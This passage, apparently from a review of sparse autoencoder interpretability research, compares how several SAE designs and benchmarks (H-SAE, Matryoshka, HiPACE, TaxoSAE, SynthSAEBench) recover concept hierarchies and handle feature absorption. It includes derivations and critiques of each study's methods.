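Most of the hierarchies were shallow, with nearly all latents at the first two levels. Only nested sparsity gave a graph with many latents at deeper levels, and some of these may be near-copies of each other. In that graph, about 1,700 latents fired together with a sibling on more than half of the images on which either fired. Such overlap was rare among top-level latents and common below them.

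In the plain TopK SAE, parents were usually more general than their children, and siblings resembled each other. But the parents' values didn't follow the children's closely, and parents seldom fired together with a child. Parents and children fired together more often in nested dictionaries, but those parents were more general than their children only about as often as chance would predict. This agrees with the point that a latent's place in a Matryoshka SAE reflects its contribution to the reconstruction, which may have little to do with generality.

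Nested sparsity produced general parents with children that often fired alongside them. This is better than its training objective seemed to imply, since a strict limit on active latents favours using one latent to represent both the comma and its being punctuation. But the strictest level in this experiment allowed 64 latents, and the loosest allowed all of them, so there was less pressure to keep a parent silent.

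The H-SAE's parent latents were almost never more general than their children, and it scored near zero on a measure where chance gives 0.5. This was mainly because the child latents fired on pictures with no clear theme, and the measure counts such latents as very general. For example, one parent represented kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no recognizable connection to either.

This is a serious failure, but it may depend on the size of the SAE. The image version had 361 top-level latents, with 32 active on any given input, so an average parent fired on 9% of all pictures. In the version with about 16,000 top-level latents that Muchane and colleagues trained on text, the figure was 0.2%. Sixteen children can divide a narrow parent into sensible cases more easily than a parent that fires on a tenth of the data.

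**Matching pursuit.** On Gemma-4, two of the three matching pursuit SAEs produced a graph, each with a single family. When Grandien and colleagues instead used masked cosine similarity to build a graph for CLIP, the parents fired on only 12% of the inputs on which their children fired. Dominance was still 0.94, because that score ignores inputs on which the parent does not fire. Grandien and colleagues warn that a high score on one requirement can be meaningless if an earlier requirement fails.

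Soft absorption occurred in every design. Each had a positive average conditional correlation, but also many families in which the correlation was negative. Matryoshka training reduced ordinary absorption but did not remove this weaker form.

How the graph is built affects the comparison. For most designs, the graph includes only links with a coverage of at least 0.9, so an SAE with severe absorption gets a smaller graph rather than a low implication score. The H-SAE is scored on all 5,776 of its links, including those that a filter would have removed. Its gate also guarantees good implication scores, whatever the latents mean. Changing the coverage threshold left the ranking of the designs mostly the same, but it can't remove the difference between graphs filtered by coverage and one fixed in advance by the architecture.

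A family can also score well for a reason that a person would reject. For example, a nested-sparsity SAE produced a "pool" latent that groups swimming pools with billiards. CLIP learned from captions, so it places pictures close together when the same word describes them. The scores for generality and sibling similarity depend on distances between image embeddings, so they can be high for different kinds of things that share a name.

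### When merging a family is cheaper

*HiPACE* tests hierarchies in text but addresses a different failure. Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang team that studied first letters) use "absorption" to mean representing several children by their common parent alone, and they ask when an SAE should do this.

Let $v$ be the direction that a family of concepts shares, and let child $i$ have the vector $v + \alpha r_i$. The directions $v$ and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ have length one and are at right angles, so $\alpha$ measures how far each child differs from the parent. If $k$ children are present at once, the activation is

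$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i.$$

The SAE pays the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent. It can use one latent per child, or only a latent for the parent with the value $k$:

| Code | Active latents | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children only | $k$ | 0 | $\lambda k$ |
| Parent only | 1 | $\alpha^2 k$ | $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$ |

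The parent latent leaves out $k$ refinements, each with a squared length of $\alpha^2$. Setting the two costs equal gives $\lambda(k-1) = \alpha^2 k$, so the boundary is

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

Above this penalty, the parent-only code has the lower loss. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is 0.50 for $k = 2$ and 0.33 for $k = 4$. When more members of the family are present at once, merging them lowers the loss at a smaller penalty.

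When $k = 1$, as for a token that is only a comma, the formula has no finite value, so no penalty makes merging worthwhile. The theory fits activations that combine several members of a family, such as the activation at the end of a list of fruits, if the model adds the fruits' vectors together there.

The derivation leaves out the code that a faithful hierarchy would use, with one latent for the parent and one for each refinement. That code has no reconstruction error, and its loss is $\lambda(k+1)$, always $\lambda$ more than that of the children-only code. Keeping both levels therefore never minimizes this loss on an input when each child can have its own latent. For a single comma, the code with the lowest loss of the three is one latent for the whole comma. If the dictionary also keeps a punctuation latent for other marks, that latent does not activate on the comma, which is feature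 absorption in the usual sense.

The researchers checked the boundary on artificial data in 30 settings, and the switch between the two codes always came within 15% of the predicted penalty. This mostly confirms the algebra, since they calculated the loss for each code directly. They also trained TopK SAEs in 16 settings. In 12 settings, the SAEs switched codes within one step of the predicted limit on active latents. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the refinements.

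### WordNet families in Pythia-160m

To test the theory on text, Zhang and colleagues collected families of nouns from WordNet, such as the kinds of fruit. They used public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model. For each family, they compared the SAE's decoder directions with directions estimated from the model's activations, one for the family and one for each of its $K$ children. The result for a family is the difference

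$$\text{gap} = s_{\text{parent}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{\text{child},j},$$

where each $s$ measures how well decoder directions match a concept. A large gap means that the dictionary represents the family better than its individual members.

The theory predicts a larger gap for families with a lower boundary, so the two should be negatively correlated. Zhang and colleagues couldn't observe $k$, the number of children present in an activation, so they estimated each family's boundary using the family's size $K$ instead. $K$ can differ from $k$, because a family with ten members may never have more than one of them present at a time.

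They chose the exact measure on 50 families, fixed every step of the analysis, then applied it to new families. This is a locked holdout, and it prevents researchers from adjusting a measure until it fits the families they report. After correcting for family size, they found:

| Layer | Correlation on the first families | Correlation on the new families | New families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 | 75 |
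| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 | 41 |

They also made 500 sets of false families by replacing the children with words from other families. None of these sets gave a correlation as strong as the real one at either layer. This comparison, called a sibling null, shows that the result doesn't arise for just any list of words.

These correlations are strong and held up on unseen families, but they don't establish that any family has merged, because a dictionary without merging could produce the same pattern. Suppose an SAE has one latent for each whole child, pointing along $v + \alpha r_i$, and no latent for any parent. If $s$ is the highest cosine similarity with a decoder direction, each child scores 1 and the parent scores $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. The gap is then −0.11 for a family with $\alpha = 0.5$ and −0.29 for one with $\alpha = 1$. Families with lower boundaries have larger gaps, as the theory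 predicts, even though no family has merged.

The false families don't rule this explanation out. Each one mixes unrelated words, so they probably differ less from one another in $\alpha$, which would weaken the correlation in any case. The researchers also didn't match the false families to the real ones in word frequency or depth in WordNet. The calculation applies most directly to layer 6, where the family's direction is the average of its members. At layer 11, the researchers used the direction along which the members vary most, because the average gave a result that chance could explain.

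A correlation over families also doesn't test the theory's claim about a threshold, because it only compares families with one another. All 75 families could lie on the same side of the threshold and still have gaps in the predicted order. Testing the threshold would require SAEs with different sparsity penalties, to check whether each family merges at its own predicted value.

Before this analysis, the team had committed in advance to a more direct test, based on which latents fire. For each family, they measured the share of words that had the same strongest latent. The theory predicted that this share would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the boundary, but the result was +0.41. The test also failed on the larger Pythia-410m. The researchers blame much of this on small families, in which a single word already makes up a large share, but they concede that the theory may not carry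 over to real SAEs. SAE users are also likely to care more about whether one latent fires for all the fruits than about how well decoder directions align.

Their intervention is similarly ambiguous. Adding a family's direction at layer 6 raised the model's score for the parent category by a median of 0.052 relative to the alternatives, and reversing the direction lowered it by 0.047. Random directions had almost no effect. But adding a child's direction had the same effect as adding the parent's. This would be expected if the vector for "apple" contains the vector for "fruit", and it doesn't show whether the model has a separate parent feature. The effect was also small, equivalent to raising the odds of the parent category by about 5%.

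### A taxonomy given in advance

In *TaxoSAE*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) also use text and conceptual categories, but they supply the hierarchy during training. They stack three SAEs, one for each level of a taxonomy, and reserve a latent for every concept. On a question such as how long a cow lives, training pushes the latent for "cow" to be the most active at the lowest level, the one for "mammal" at the next and the one for "vertebrate" at the top. The questions need labels only for the lowest level, because the taxonomy determines the higher-level labels.

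They tested this on GPT-2 small with two taxonomies, one of animals and one of biographical facts, each with 18 concepts at the lowest level and six in the middle. When they asked the model about higher-level concepts that no training question had mentioned, the right latent was the most active 31 percentage points more often than in the best comparison SAE. Switching off a concept's latent reduced accuracy on questions about that concept to 0–2%, while accuracy on questions about other concepts stayed at 91–100%.

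TaxoSAE's better detection may come more from the labels than from the stack, since a flat SAE with labels for the higher levels identified concepts about as well as TaxoSAE did. When the researchers edited latents to swap one concept for another, they succeeded 5.5% of the time with the flat SAE and 84.7% with TaxoSAE. The flat SAE also failed to keep the levels consistent. The links between levels therefore seem to help mainly with changing a concept, where an edit from "cow" to "beetle" should also change "mammal".

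The most relevant test for finding hierarchies uses concepts missing from the SAEs' training. An SAE might learn "insect" from questions about honeybees, then be tested on a question about beetles. This resembles training a punctuation detector without commas and then testing it on commas. The latent for the broader concept was often still the most active one, and accuracy on the missing concepts was up to 38 points higher than in the comparison SAEs. These results suggest that the activations for beetles and honeybees share something that the SAE can use.

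However, Guo and colleagues had first fine-tuned the language model on questions about which concepts fall under which, so the shared direction may come from that fine-tuning rather than from ordinary text. They also score each level by its most active reserved latent, so the scores can't show whether a parent latent fails to activate on some of its cases, as in absorption. The experiment shows that an SAE can represent a taxonomy that people give it, but doesn't test whether an SAE trained without labels finds one.

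### Artificial data with a known tree

In artificial data, researchers know every feature and every link between them, so they can check an SAE's latents directly. Most earlier data sets of this kind had no more than a few dozen features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built one with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so its features overlap, as they presumably do in a language model.

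Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has a root and three levels below it, and every parent has four children. A child can be present only when its parent is, siblings cannot be present together, and a child is stronger when its parent is stronger. "Punctuation mark" could be a root, with "comma" as one of its children and "comma before a quotation" below that. The data also include correlations between features, and some features are much rarer than others. An activation contains about 34 features on average.

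The researchers trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents. They used fewer latents than features because they assume SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features. They matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and measured how well the latent's firing detects that feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88 at their best sparsity. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

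Every feature in these data is a direction by construction, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 can't come from features that aren't directions, which is how researchers often explain the failures of SAEs on language models. The success of the probes shows that the information was available, so the fault must lie in the SAEs or their training.

Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations most accurately but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the other SAEs' reconstructions got worse. The matching pursuit SAEs' reconstructions got better, but these SAEs matched the true features less well. The matching pursuit encoder seems to exploit accidental overlaps between features, which helps explain why it recovered a small tree perfectly without superposition but had so much absorption on GPT-2. The tight limit on steps may not be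 the only cause of that absorption.

The designs ranked the same in a version with narrower, deeper trees, where each parent had two children and there were up to six levels below the root. But the benchmark scores features one at a time and doesn't check whether a latent has the right parent in the SAE. The average score could also remain high even if every root latent missed many of its cases, because the 128 roots would account for only 3% of the 4,096 latents. Since the data record which features are present, one could score the roots separately and calculate implication and conditional correlation for every true link. A faithful SAE should score well on conditional correlation here, because a child's strength depends on its parent's.

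Researchers can also use the artificial features to check the tests for real models. Chanin used them in the audit of SAEBench, where targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal were the two measures that failed. In some versions, both scores fell as an SAE trained for longer, which would make a less trained SAE look better. When researchers switched off many latents at once, SAEs that matched the true features better scored worse on spurious correlation removal.

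Matryoshka SAEs had a considerable lead over all six alternatives on these two removal tests, and the case for reweighting their losses depends partly on those results. Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three random seeds each. On several measures, including some versions of both removal tests, a different SAE scored best with each seed, so a researcher could have learned little about which was best from one run of each. The audit didn't cover the first-letter absorption rate, where Matryoshka SAEs had about a tenfold advantage, and their lead in recovering artificial features doesn't depend on the removal tests.
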